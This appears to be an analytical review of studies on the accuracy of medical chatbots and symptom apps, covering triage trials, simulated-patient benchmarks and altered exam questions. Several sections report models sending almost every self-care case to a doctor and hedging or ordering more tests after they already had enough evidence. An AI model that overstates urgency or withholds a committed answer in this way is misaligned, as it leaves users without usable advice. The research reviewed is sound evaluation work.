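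If the participants had typed their own messages, they would probably have given ChatGPT fewer facts, and Ada's lead might have grown. But people also misread an app's questions, and Kopka and colleagues note that small differences in input can change the app's recommendation.

### Did the app simply give better advice?

*Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) tested the tools without users on the larger set of 45 cases from which the trial's cases came. Twelve apps averaged 67.8 percent accuracy and five language models 67.6 percent. On these figures the two kinds of tool were equally accurate, so Ada's greater help to people in the trial would have to come from how they read the results, rather than from its advice being right more often.

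The averages are misleading, though, because the tools did well on different kinds of cases. The apps were right on 46.8 percent of self-care cases and the language models on 6.2 percent. On cases that needed a doctor, the models were right 95.3 percent of the time and the apps 76.4 percent. Judging from its percentages, the trial also seems to have used a larger share of self-care cases (11 of 27) than the full set contains (13 of 45).

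If we apply the tools' accuracy on each type of case to the trial's mix of cases, the average app would score about 64 percent and the average language model about 56. People in the trial scored 64.5 percent after seeing Ada's advice and 54.2 percent after seeing ChatGPT's. The difference in the accuracy of the advice could therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the groups, even if people read both kinds of result equally well.

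The match is this close partly by luck, because the estimate uses averages over many tools instead of figures for Ada and ChatGPT. The scoring also favoured the apps, because two students entered every case into each app and the researchers counted the app as correct if either student got the right answer. But the match is also close when Ada's own results are used. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70 percent, when researchers tested it alone, and the people who used it scored within about six points of that.

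ChatGPT's weakness on self-care, like the models' poor triage in the Oxford trial, is hard to attribute to either brittleness or failed interaction. The language models mostly got these cases wrong even when given the full text, so interaction can't be the main cause. Brittleness isn't clearly the cause either. The five models had recognised only 18.7 percent of self-care cases in an older set written by clinicians, so their performance had little room to fall. They seem to have tended to send people to a doctor however the case was written.

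The models averaged 67.6 percent on the patients' own posts and 57.8 percent on the cases clinicians wrote. A brittle model should do worse on the patients' posts, but the comparison is a weak test of brittleness because most of the difference comes from the mix of cases. Two-thirds of the patients' posts called for an ordinary doctor's visit, the answer these models give most readily, whereas the clinicians' set appears to be divided equally among the three levels of care.

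### What people made of the advice

How the tools presented information may still have played some part. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who thought aloud while using one of the tools themselves. One was fairly sure that a case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. The participant still wanted to rule those out, but was now confused. People who were confused in this way tended to choose more urgent care and let a doctor sort out the possibilities.

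Another participant found ChatGPT's reply generic. It recommended an appointment especially if the symptoms were new or getting worse, although he had already described them. Ada's users liked the numbers it attached to each condition, such as "4 out of 100 people", and ChatGPT's users wished it had given some. Both groups complained that the tools didn't explain how they reached their advice.

These accounts make it plausible that a clearer reply would help, but most of the interviewees were the researchers' friends, relatives and wider contacts, and the interviews don't measure how much a clearer reply would improve accuracy. A trial could measure this by varying the advice and its presentation separately. Some participants would see Ada's recommendation written as a chatbot reply, and others would see ChatGPT's recommendation on an app's result screen.

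The result also applies to only one app, which the researchers picked because it had done well in earlier tests. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a systematic review, found that apps' accuracy on self-triage ranged from 11.5 to 90.0 percent, while language models' ranged from 57.8 to 76.0 percent. Someone who downloads an app without checking its record could easily get worse advice than from a chatbot.

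### Newer chatbots and the same cases

The trial used ChatGPT as it was in early 2024. A newer model might do better, but the self-care results from the test of 22 ChatGPT models described earlier give little reason to expect this from models up to GPT-5.2, the most recent tested. Using the same 45 cases, Kopka and colleagues found that nine of the 22, including GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, never recognised a case fit for self-care. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 did so about 1 percent of the time, and all but one of its 217 errors overstated the urgency. The best model on the self-care cases, o4-mini-high, was right 48 percent of the time.

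If a chatbot tells everyone to see a doctor, its advice doesn't help anyone decide whether to go.

Part of this failure seems to come from where the model sets the threshold between self-care and seeking care. Kopka and colleagues also tried counting only the least urgent of a model's ten answers to each case. With o4-mini-high, this raised accuracy on self-care cases from 48 to 77 percent. The rule inevitably produces more self-care answers, right or wrong, but across the models it did not greatly reduce accuracy on the other cases. The set contained only two emergencies, so it is a poor test of whether the rule is safe, and the researchers advise the public against using the rule.

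This was a test of models without users. There seem to be no trials yet that measure whether lay people decide correctly with a 2026 model. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that the evidence on symptom assessment consisted mainly of people's reports of their own views and use. Experiments on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice mostly recorded intentions, and people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's.

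According to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, Kopka thinks language models have more potential inside quality-assured applications such as symptom checkers than in their makers' chat windows.

### DeepSeek against a search engine

A much larger randomised trial has tested a somewhat newer chatbot with 6,360 lay adults in mainland China, but its results do not seem to have been published. The trial ran from late April to 1 July 2025, according to its public registration, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*.

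Each participant read one of 48 short cases, listed up to three possible causes in order of likelihood, and chose among four levels of care, from immediate care to managing at home. One group then consulted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in its V3 or R1 version, while the other used a search engine. Everyone answered the same questions again. The researchers also gave the cases to 33 experienced general physicians and, without a human user, to four models, including both versions of DeepSeek.

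The search-engine group is an important comparison because Bean and colleagues found that chatbot users did no better than a control group who mostly used search engines. But participants in their Oxford trial answered only once, so nobody knows what each would have said without help. In the Huazhong study, participants answer both before and after using a tool, which can show how often people change a wrong answer to a right one and how often they change a right answer to a wrong one. The study also has nearly five times as many cases as the Oxford trial, so a few unusual cases would affect its results less.

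The physicians' answers would help assess brittleness by showing how well competent clinicians do on the same cases. If the researchers also apply the three-condition limit to the models, it removes the advantage of longer lists that complicated the Oxford comparison.

The two versions of DeepSeek allow another test, because only R1 reasons at length before it answers. If R1 did better than V3 alone but its users did no better than V3's, the interaction would have kept users from benefiting from R1's extra ability. This comparison would be weaker than the main one, because the registration describes random assignment only between DeepSeek and the search engine.

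If users did better with one tool than the other, several explanations would still be possible. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that search results are fragmented, hard for lay people to judge, and may put severe or unlikely conditions first. A chatbot combines the information into one answer and adapts it to what the user has said. The researchers would need the conversations and search histories as well as the final answers to find out which of these differences mattered.

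The rules for excluding participants could also bias the result. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who finished in under 360 seconds with DeepSeek, but only those who finished in under 180 seconds with the search engine. Chatting may take longer, but a careless person who took five minutes would be kept in the search engine group and excluded from the DeepSeek group. The researchers also planned to exclude answers such as "don't know", which would remove people who gave up after a confusing reply, a clear case of interaction failure. Any published results should state how many people each rule removed from each group.

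### A chatbot that asks before it answers

Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) at Google Research changed how the chatbot itself held a conversation, which neither of these trials did. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, they used instructions and further training to make Gemini 2.5 Flash ask for missing details, and called the result the Wayfinding AI. They had interviewed 33 people about their own health questions and found that people valued being asked for details even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. One early version had instructions to ask four to ten questions before answering.

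The team then ran a blinded study with 130 American adults who each had a health question of their own. Each participant discussed their question with both the Wayfinding AI and the unmodified Gemini, in random order, for at least three minutes each. They rated each chatbot and then said which they preferred. The Wayfinding AI did better on helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored its answers, and efficiency.

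These are users' opinions, and the study did not measure whether anyone reached a correct decision. It could hardly have done so, because participants brought real problems for which the researchers had no reference answers. The researchers also told participants not to treat the replies as medical advice or act on them.

Users' opinions are a poor substitute for measuring how well they do with a chatbot. In the Oxford trial, people who used GPT-4o did worse than the control group but were more willing to recommend chatbots. Patients also can't easily tell whether a chatbot has asked the right question. Someone with stomach pain might find a question about stress relevant without knowing that the location of the pain mattered more.

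Users may also have preferred the Wayfinding AI partly for its page layout. The Wayfinding AI kept its questions in the main column and showed its best answer so far in a separate panel, which made that answer easy to find. The unmodified Gemini put everything in one column.

The study shows that developers can make a chatbot ask more questions and that users will tolerate them. It is still unclear whether the questions draw out the decisive facts. Researchers could test this by giving lay users cases with known answers, as in the Oxford trial, and randomly assigning each user to the Wayfinding AI or the unmodified Gemini, both with the same page layout. They could count how many of the decisive facts users gave each chatbot before it offered advice, and how many users made the right decision.

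## Simulated patients and models that must take the history themselves

A simulated patient has the whole written case and answers whatever the model under test asks, so researchers know what it would have said if the model had asked a better question. They rarely know this about a real person who consults a chatbot. Researchers can give a model the same case twice, once as a complete text and once as a conversation in which it has to ask for the facts. If the model scores lower in the conversation, a human user can't be the cause, because none took part.

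### The same case in four formats

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, ran this comparison with a test called CRAFT-MD. It has 2,000 cases, of which 1,800 come from the licensing-exam questions in MedQA. They tested the November 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Mistral-v2-7b and LLaMA-2-7b. These models are now old and their scores are outdated, but the design is still useful.

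The researchers told each model to act as a doctor, ask one short question at a time until it was fully confident, and then name a single diagnosis. They told the simulated patient to answer in one sentence of lay language, reveal nothing beyond what the question asked, and invent no symptoms. They then compared four formats:

- the full vignette
- the conversation
- the patient's opening message alone, with no chance to ask anything
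- a summary, in which GPT-3.5 rewrote everything the patient had said during the conversation as one paragraph

The models answered in each format with four options to choose from and again with none. The percentages of correct diagnoses were as follows.

| Model | Options | Full vignette | Opening message | Conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | four | 82.0 | 52.0 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
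| GPT-4 | none | 48.6 | 13.3 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | four | 65.7 | 43.5 | 46.7 | 50.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 37.5 | 12.3 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | four | 63.7 | 44.8 | 42.6 | 51.3 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | none | 22.2 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | four | 39.5 | 30.4 | 31.9 | 33.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | none | 16.9 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 8.1 |

Every model did worse in conversation than with the vignette. GPT-4's accuracy fell 19 points with answer options and 22 without them. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the same method to neurosurgery board questions, and accuracy also fell.

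GPT-4's accuracy fell even more, by 33 points, when the researchers gave it the complete vignette but removed the answer options, a change that involved no conversation. Dermatologists who answered the skin cases scored 86 percent with options and 87 percent without, so a competent clinician can cope with this change, and much of GPT-4's drop looks like brittleness. Some of the drop occurred because several of the exam vignettes fit more than one diagnosis without the options. The models scored higher on the skin cases that fit only one.

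### Facts never obtained and facts badly combined

The summary contains only what the patient said in the conversation. If a model does better with the summary than with the conversation, it had obtained useful facts but failed to put them together across the turns. Any remaining distance between the summary and the vignette should come from facts it never obtained. For GPT-4 with options, the loss divides like this:

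vignette − conversation = (vignette − summary) + (summary − conversation)

19.3 = 15.1 + 4.2

On this reading, about four-fifths of GPT-4's loss came from missing facts. Without answer options, the summary recovered less than 1 of the 22 points lost, and that gain was not statistically significant. Failure to combine the facts well mattered more for Mistral, which recovered 8.7 of its 21.1 lost points when it had answer options.

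But 15.1 points is too high an estimate of the effect of poor questions. Some vignettes include examination findings and laboratory results, but the researchers told the model to ask about age, sex, symptoms, medical history, medications and family history, and didn't mention tests. A model that followed its instructions could miss a decisive blood result. The wording also changed. In a sample that dermatologists checked, all the vignettes contained medical terms, while the patient used them in only 7 percent of conversations. A brittle model that needs clinical prose would do worse with the summary for that reason alone. GPT-3.5 also wrote the summaries from the patient's lines without the doctor's questions, so a bare "no" could lose its meaning.

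The dermatologists' review of 180 conversations about skin disease gives more direct evidence. They judged that GPT-4 had gathered all the relevant history in 71 percent of its conversations and GPT-3.5 in 31 percent. In nearly half of its conversations, GPT-4 stopped asking questions before the patient had said enough for the dermatologists to settle on a single most likely diagnosis.

### MedRoundsQA and fifteen newer models

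Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) removed some of these ambiguities in *MedRoundsQA*. They turned 1,387 exam and journal cases into records with 24 fields, such as the position of a symptom, past diagnoses and tobacco use, and physicians corrected the records. Each model received the examination and laboratory findings at the start and had up to 20 turns to ask the simulated patient for the rest. The researchers compared its diagnosis with the one it gave when it saw the whole record. Neither version of the test offered answer options.

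All fifteen models did worse in conversation, by 13 to 39 percentage points. They scored 33 to 72 percent with the complete record and 17 to 42 percent in conversation. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open model, scored highest in both settings but fell from 72 to 42 percent. GPT-4o, which the Oxford trial also used, fell from 67 to 32 percent. The newest of the fifteen models date from early 2026, so the results don't cover the strongest models available now.

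A language model acting as judge rated 90 to 99 percent of the models' questions relevant, yet those questions drew out only 10 to 37 percent of the information in the records. Drawing out more information did not reliably improve diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 30 percent and reached the right diagnosis 25 percent of the time, while Kimi-K2.5 covered 14 percent and had the best score. When the researchers allowed longer conversations, accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. OpenAI says its current models ask follow-up questions about six times as often, but this does not by itself show that they diagnose better, because a model can ask many relevant questions without asking the one that would distinguish between two diagnoses.

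### Why 943 consultations failed

Mohamed and colleagues then classified the faults in 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Flash. A consultation could have several faults. The models had scored 66 to 67 percent with complete records and 27 to 32 percent in conversation.

| Fault | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The model hedged, or recommended more tests, after it had obtained enough evidence | 40% |
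| It never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive | 30% |
| It named a broad syndrome where the case supported a specific disease | 13% |
| It gave no usable diagnosis | 9% |

Better questions would not fix the most common fault, because the model already had the evidence but did not commit to an answer. This differs from the CRAFT-MD result, where GPT-4 seemed mainly to lack facts, but the MedRoundsQA models were given the test results at the start.

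The strict marking probably increased the share of errors attributed to hedging. An answer such as "appendicitis vs. gastroenteritis" counted as wrong even if the patient had appendicitis. In the Oxford trial, it would have counted as naming a relevant condition. Hedging may also do less harm than a wrong diagnosis when someone is deciding whether to go to hospital, since both conditions may call for the same care. MedRoundsQA scores only the diagnosis, so it can't show how often that happens. Still, the researchers had told the models to finish with one best working diagnosis, and they marked answers based on complete records just as strictly, so strict marking alone can't explain the fall in scores.

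One of the failed consultations concerns a 63-year-old man who is tired and confused. He drinks heavily and has a long history of smoking. His blood pressure, heart, lungs and abdomen are normal, and his feet are not swollen. His blood sodium is 110 milliequivalents per litre, far below the normal minimum of about 135, and his urine is more concentrated than it should be at that level. He has the syndrome of inappropriate antidiuretic hormone secretion (SIADH), in which an excess of one hormone makes the kidneys retain water, diluting the sodium in the blood.

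The model asked about his symptoms and habits for all 20 turns and ended without a diagnosis. Mohamed and colleagues count this as a failure to give a usable answer, but the trouble began much earlier, and a more talkative patient would not have prevented it. Under the test's rules, the model should have had the sodium result before its first question. A doctor who saw that result would have started by asking what could be causing it.

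At least one of the published failures may be due to an error in the answer key. The official diagnosis for a four-year-old with leukaemia is a myeloid type, and the model answered lymphoblastic. According to the record, the child's cells tested negative for a typical myeloid enzyme and positive for four markers of B cells, the cells from which the lymphoblastic type usually arises. On that evidence, the model's answer looks at least as good as the official one. Errors like this lower the scores in both formats, so they don't explain the gap between them.

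### A failure that fits both explanations

These results meet the definitions of both interaction failure and brittleness. The models could often name the disease from the complete record but missed it in conversation, which is interaction failure. But taking a history is ordinary work for a clinician, and a model whose accuracy drops by about half when it has to take one is brittle. The results count against one popular version of the interaction explanation, in which the public is at fault and the model is not.

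That argument requires evidence that competent clinicians could have handled the same interviews. Three resident physicians interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. They were right an average of 48 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for five of the models, and they took about 7 turns to the models' 12. The residents still missed about half the cases, so the interviews were hard for physicians too. Mohamed and colleagues don't report how the residents scored with complete records, so it is unclear how much having to interview the patient lowered their accuracy.

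### When the same information arrives over several turns

Models also do worse on non-medical tasks when they receive them in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school arithmetic, and split each into fragments. In one arithmetic problem, the model must work out how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long the boy needs, then supplies one fact per message.

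Across 15 models, performance fell by an average of 39 percent relative to the score with the complete instruction. GPT-4.1 went from 92 to 71 percent on the arithmetic. When Laban and Hayashi gave the models all the fragments together as a list, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the change in wording explains little of the loss. Most of the loss comes from spreading the information over turns, and two turns were enough to cause it.

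The researchers ran every task ten times per model to see whether the ability had gone or had only become erratic. They define aptitude as the 90th-percentile score over repeated runs, and unreliability as the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

A = P90, U = P90 − P10

Aptitude fell by 16 percent on average, while unreliability more than doubled. Good and bad runs of the same instruction typically differed by 50 points. The models could still solve many of the tasks in conversation, but whether they did depended heavily on chance, which matters because a person asking about a symptom usually has the conversation only once.

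Laban and Hayashi trace the problem partly to early answers. The models guessed at missing details, proposed a solution, and kept relying on it after later messages had contradicted the guesses. Restating all the facts in a last message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 percent when it received the complete instruction at the start, 59 percent when the instruction was split across the conversation, and 77 percent when a last message restated everything. Scores fell about as much for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models in the study that reason at length before answering, as for the others.

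In this experiment the simulated user eventually supplies every fact, unless the model solves the task sooner, so missing information can't explain the drop in performance. In CRAFT-MD the model has to ask for the facts, and it never gets many of them. A medical chatbot faces both problems, and training it to ask more questions makes the conversation longer, which gives it more turns in which to go wrong.

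### Rearranging the interview

If the model has the medical knowledge but fails to use it in conversation, a better-organised interview should recover some of the lost accuracy without retraining. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, tested this on 4,421 cases. GPT-4o diagnosed 47.1 percent correctly in a plain interview with a simulated patient and 66.8 percent when given the full text of the case. The researchers then made it ask for age and sex first, kept a running clinical summary, and added components that proposed diagnoses and looked for missing evidence. These changes raised its accuracy to 57.4 percent, closing about half the gap.

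GPT-4o's score depended heavily on when it started comparing possible diagnoses. The researchers showed it its own list of candidate diagnoses and told it to ask questions that would distinguish between them, as doctors do. With the same model and instruction, it scored 52.8 percent when it began this at turn 10, but 34.7 percent when it began at turn 2, well below the plain interview. Sanghvi and colleagues attribute the drop to anchoring, in which a weak early guess steers the rest of the questions.

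This is good evidence that some of the lost accuracy was recoverable, but we can't credit all ten points to the interview. The added components include a database of diseases and a panel of simulated specialists, and GPT-4o had neither when it read the full text. On the 200 cases taken from CRAFT-MD, the improved interview scored 66.5 percent and the full text 65.5. An interview can't yield more facts than the case contains, so part of the gain probably came from better diagnosis rather than better questions. Two other models also gained less, 2.3 points for Grok-4.1 and 3.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The running summary alone added about 2 points, similar to the small gains from summaries in CRAFT-MD.

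### Can a simulated patient stand in for a real one?

Real patients are often vague or forgetful, and some resist a doctor's suggestions, as Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) point out in *MTDiag*. In the Oxford trial, results from simulated users did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A model's score with simulated patients is therefore a poor predictor of how well the public would do with it.

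Simulated patients are usually defended as a way to find the cause of the failure, since a drop in performance with a cooperative simulated patient can't be the fault of a human user. That argument holds for diagnosis. CRAFT-MD's patient replied accurately more than 99.9 percent of the time when the answer was in the case. But these simulated patients never have to read a list of conditions and choose one, so tests that use them can't reproduce the 34 points that the Oxford trial lost after the models had named a relevant condition.

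Some failures in these tests may also come from the simulated patient rather than the model. A simulated patient tells the truth but volunteers almost nothing, because its instructions forbid it, whereas a worried person will often mention an operation last month without being asked. And if a vignette doesn't say whether the patient has a cough, the simulated patient may answer that it isn't sure, when almost any real patient would know. Sanghvi and colleagues concede that real patients rarely keep saying "I don't know", and Johri and colleagues accept that their simulated patient's answers to questions outside the vignette may have led them to underestimate the models. Laban and Hayashi expect their own test to overestimate the models, because real users wander off the subject and may never supply all the facts.

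The comparison with resident physicians is the best answer to this difficulty. The residents worked with the same reticent patient and still got nearly twice as many cases right as the models. Mohamed and colleagues also had three language models play the patient, and GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 29 and 31 percent. This is weaker support, because all three simulated patients followed the same instructions and could differ from real people in the same ways.

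Some researchers are trying to make simulated patients more lifelike. Mohamed and colleagues varied the patient's education while keeping the medical record fixed, and the models' accuracy rose by 7 to 8 points from the least to the most educated. This could reflect brittleness to wording, but the models may also have received more facts and a few hints, because the educated patients were instructed to give longer answers and those with graduate degrees or medical training could suggest diagnoses. Chouayfati and colleagues generate their patients' sentences with a model trained on what people actually typed to ChatGPT, so the patients should hedge and leave things out as ordinary users do. Researchers would have to give simulated patients and real people the same cases to find out whether they go wrong in the same places.

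## Exam questions altered so that familiar patterns no longer give the answer

Altering written exam questions is a direct way to look for brittleness in a model, provided a competent clinician could still answer them. There is no conversation, so if the model's score falls, the cause must lie in the model or the test, not in a user or simulated patient.

Researchers who alter exam questions suspect that models pass medical exams by matching patterns. Exam questions are repetitive, and in them a drowsy patient on a blood thinner usually has a bleed in the brain. A model trained on thousands of such questions could learn which answers tend to follow which phrases, and score well without working out what is wrong with the patient. Ordinary exam scores can't show whether this is happening, because pattern matching and reasoning lead to the same answers. The scores are also close to the maximum.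 In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered between 95.6 and 97.2 percent of 793 Japanese licensing questions correctly. To distinguish pattern matching from reasoning, a researcher has to change a question so that the familiar answer is no longer right.

### Taking away the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct answer to each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Six models answered the original and altered versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

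In the example that Bedi and colleagues print, the original answer is "Reassurance". A similar, invented question might concern a two-week-old boy whose breasts are slightly swollen. He feeds well, has no fever, and his skin isn't red. The options for the next step are reassurance, antibiotics, a hormone test and an ultrasound scan. The swelling comes from his mother's hormones and goes away by itself, so the answer is reassurance. The altered version replaces "reassurance" with "None of the other answers". A competent clinician would still know that the baby needs no tests or treatment, and would choose the new option. A model that had merely learned to link healthy newborns with the word "reassurance" would no longer find that word among the options, and might choose the ultrasound scan because it sounds harmless.

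Every model did worse on the altered questions.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The table gives a range for three of the models because the paper's text and the paper's own table match the falls to different models. The margins of error are wide because there were so few questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the fall could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points. The printed margins also seem to be calculated from 74 questions rather than 68. The larger falls are too big for this to matter much.

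The two versions don't test quite the same clinical reasoning, although Bedi and colleagues argue that they do and that a model that truly reasoned would therefore have kept its score. To answer the original, a model only has to recognise the best option, but in the altered version it has to decide that every remaining option is wrong and not just second best. In the renal colic question described earlier, a doctor who could no longer choose to strain the urine might reasonably pick the next best step. The clinician's check should have removed most questions of this kind, and it removed about a third of the sample. But no doctors sat the altered test, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen.

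### Reasoning, or reluctance to pick an odd option?

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) introduced the replacement in *None of the Others* and tested it on exam questions from many subjects. They note that "none of the others" is a common exam option but is rarely correct. A model may have learned to avoid it, as many students do.

The results of Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that some models avoided the right option. On MMLU, a public set of questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9 percent after the replacement. A model that didn't know the answers and guessed among the four options would have scored about 25 percent, so the much lower score suggests that something was steering it away from the right answer. The researchers interpret the drops in scores as a sign that models rely on memory instead of reasoning. But avoiding an option because it is usually wrong is an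 exam technique, and is little evidence of how a model would assess a patient.

Researchers could easily check how much this habit matters. They could replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers", keep the correct one, and count how often the model chooses each. They could also have the model write its own answer before it sees the options. If it writes "reassure the mother" and then picks the ultrasound scan, its medical judgement was sound and the answer format caused the error (forced single-letter answers raise a similar problem in the triage tests discussed below). Bedi and colleagues report neither check, so an unknown part of the falls in accuracy they found may have nothing to do with medicine.

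Models trained to reason at length had the smallest drops in score in both studies. In the English version of MMLU, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 17 percent of its original score and o3-mini 27 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 53 percent. This result fits the pattern-matching and reluctance accounts equally well, because checking each option in turn would both reduce a model's need for familiar phrases and help it overcome a habit. The percentage lost is also a poor measure of reasoning. Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models in the study, lost a smaller share than GPT-4o, but its original score was only 40 percent.

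Sánchez Salido and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public, to test whether the models had memorised particular questions. The average loss was about 50 percent, compared with 57 percent on MMLU. Memorisation may explain some of the difference, but most of the loss remained on questions the models are unlikely to have seen.

### A test that doctors took too

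In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tested both doctors and models with mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions. They wrote the questions to exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a habit that solved earlier problems gets in the way of solving a new one. Some questions contain a familiar cue and a fact that cancels it. Others give a test result near the usual threshold for treatment but describe a patient to whom that threshold doesn't apply. About half of all the questions include the option of seeking more information.

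One question describes a patient who is on a blood thinner, which usually points to a bleed in the brain, but who has no brain. GPT-4o answered that a bleed was possible because the recording of the patient's brain activity was abnormal. Kim and colleagues expect a doctor to realise that the recording could hardly be normal, and to ask about the patient's history before considering treatment. Their reasoning is weaker than they suggest, because blood vessels in the membranes inside the skull can also bleed. The models made clearer mistakes on other questions. For a patient with an amputated limb, o1 suggested rechecking the blood pressure on the forehead and claimed that special cuffs exist for this. GPT-4o also missed that the first step with a patient who appears unconscious is to try to wake them.

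Five doctors averaged 66 percent. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52 percent, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50, and o1 with 48. The doctors' lead was statistically significant, though all of these models are now old. Three physicians had reviewed each question and kept only those that at least two of them thought reasonable for a medical graduate. These results are better evidence of brittleness than those of Bedi and colleagues because they include the comparison with clinicians that the definition requires.

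Doctors also missed a third of the questions, so people fall for familiar patterns too, though apparently not the same ones as models. On the 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong, the doctors averaged 36 percent and DeepSeek-R1 51 percent. On the other 80, the doctors averaged 73 percent, while DeepSeek-R1's overall score implies about 52. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well on the questions that doctors found hard as on the rest. A doctor checking a model's advice might catch errors that the model can't, and vice versa, though 20 questions are too few to be sure.

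The fact that doctors outscored the models deserves more weight than the size of the gap. Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to trip up language models, and questions aimed at doctors' habits might have put the models ahead. The questions also have no ordinary versions for comparison, so we can't measure how much the twist itself lowered anyone's score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such questions are unlikely to come up in practice.

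The models also tended to repeat their mistakes. Each answered every question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by a few days, and even the best gave more consistent answers than their accuracy justified. Someone who asked again to check the advice might well get the same wrong answer.

### When the facts change and the diagnosis doesn't

Removing the right option changes the exam but not the patient. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, changed the patient. They built 5,383 pairs of cases written in the first person. In the second case of each pair, a language model had replaced the few findings that separate one disease from its closest rival, so that the rival became the correct diagnosis. Chen and colleagues then measured how often a model stuck to its first diagnosis:

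trap rate = pairs in which the model gives the original diagnosis both times ÷ pairs in which it solves the original case

The trap rate was 52 percent for GPT-5, 61 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions had no odd option, so reluctance to choose one can't explain these rates. DeepSeek-R1, which had done well on the "none" replacement, had a trap rate of 46 percent. Long reasoning evidently protects a model from some changes to the questions but not others. In more than a third of the GPT-5 errors that Chen and colleagues examined, the model ignored the decisive symptoms completely.

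However, the original cases were also hard. GPT-5 solved 54 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 42 percent. Chen and colleagues had picked cases where the source data gave the two rival diseases almost equal probability. A model that always preferred the same disease could get the original right and the altered version wrong. Its errors would look like fixation even if it had never really diagnosed either case. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96 percent, but no physicians took the test.

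Chen and colleagues kept a pair of original and edited cases only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that the edited case pointed to the new diagnosis. But when the same three models had to diagnose the edited cases themselves, they gave the original diagnosis in 46 to 61 percent of the pairs whose originals they had solved. They seem to have often been able to recognise the right diagnosis when someone proposed it, but not to reach it on their own. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, this could be a failure of performance rather than competence. It would still count as brittleness here, because a clinician has to think of the diagnosis without being prompted.

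*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) goes much further, concluding from four other clinical tasks that such failures come from a flaw in the models' architecture and that making models larger won't be enough to fix it. Reasoning models' scores fell less on the "none" questions, which doesn't refute this conclusion because those models differ from the others more in training than in size. But it does suggest that training can reduce at least some of the weakness. There seem to be no published scores on any of these altered questions for models released in 2026, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains.

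### Missing images and shuffled options

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research tested models on questions that combine a short case with a medical image. They picked 40 questions and replaced each image with one that fitted a wrong option, making that option correct while the text stayed the same. GPT-5's score fell from 83 to 52 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81 to 48 percent. This resembles the MedEinst result and has the same kind of uncertainty, since Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

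Gu and colleagues also removed the images altogether. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image, GPT-5 scored 66 percent with the image and 38 percent without it. Random guessing would have scored 20 percent. The score without the image was worryingly high, because a competent clinician would have said that the questions were unanswerable. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3 percent, but it often refused to answer, which was probably the best behaviour. When they replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without the image dropped to 20 percent. The 18 points above chance had apparently come from familiar combinations of questions and options, and perhaps from online questions in its training data.

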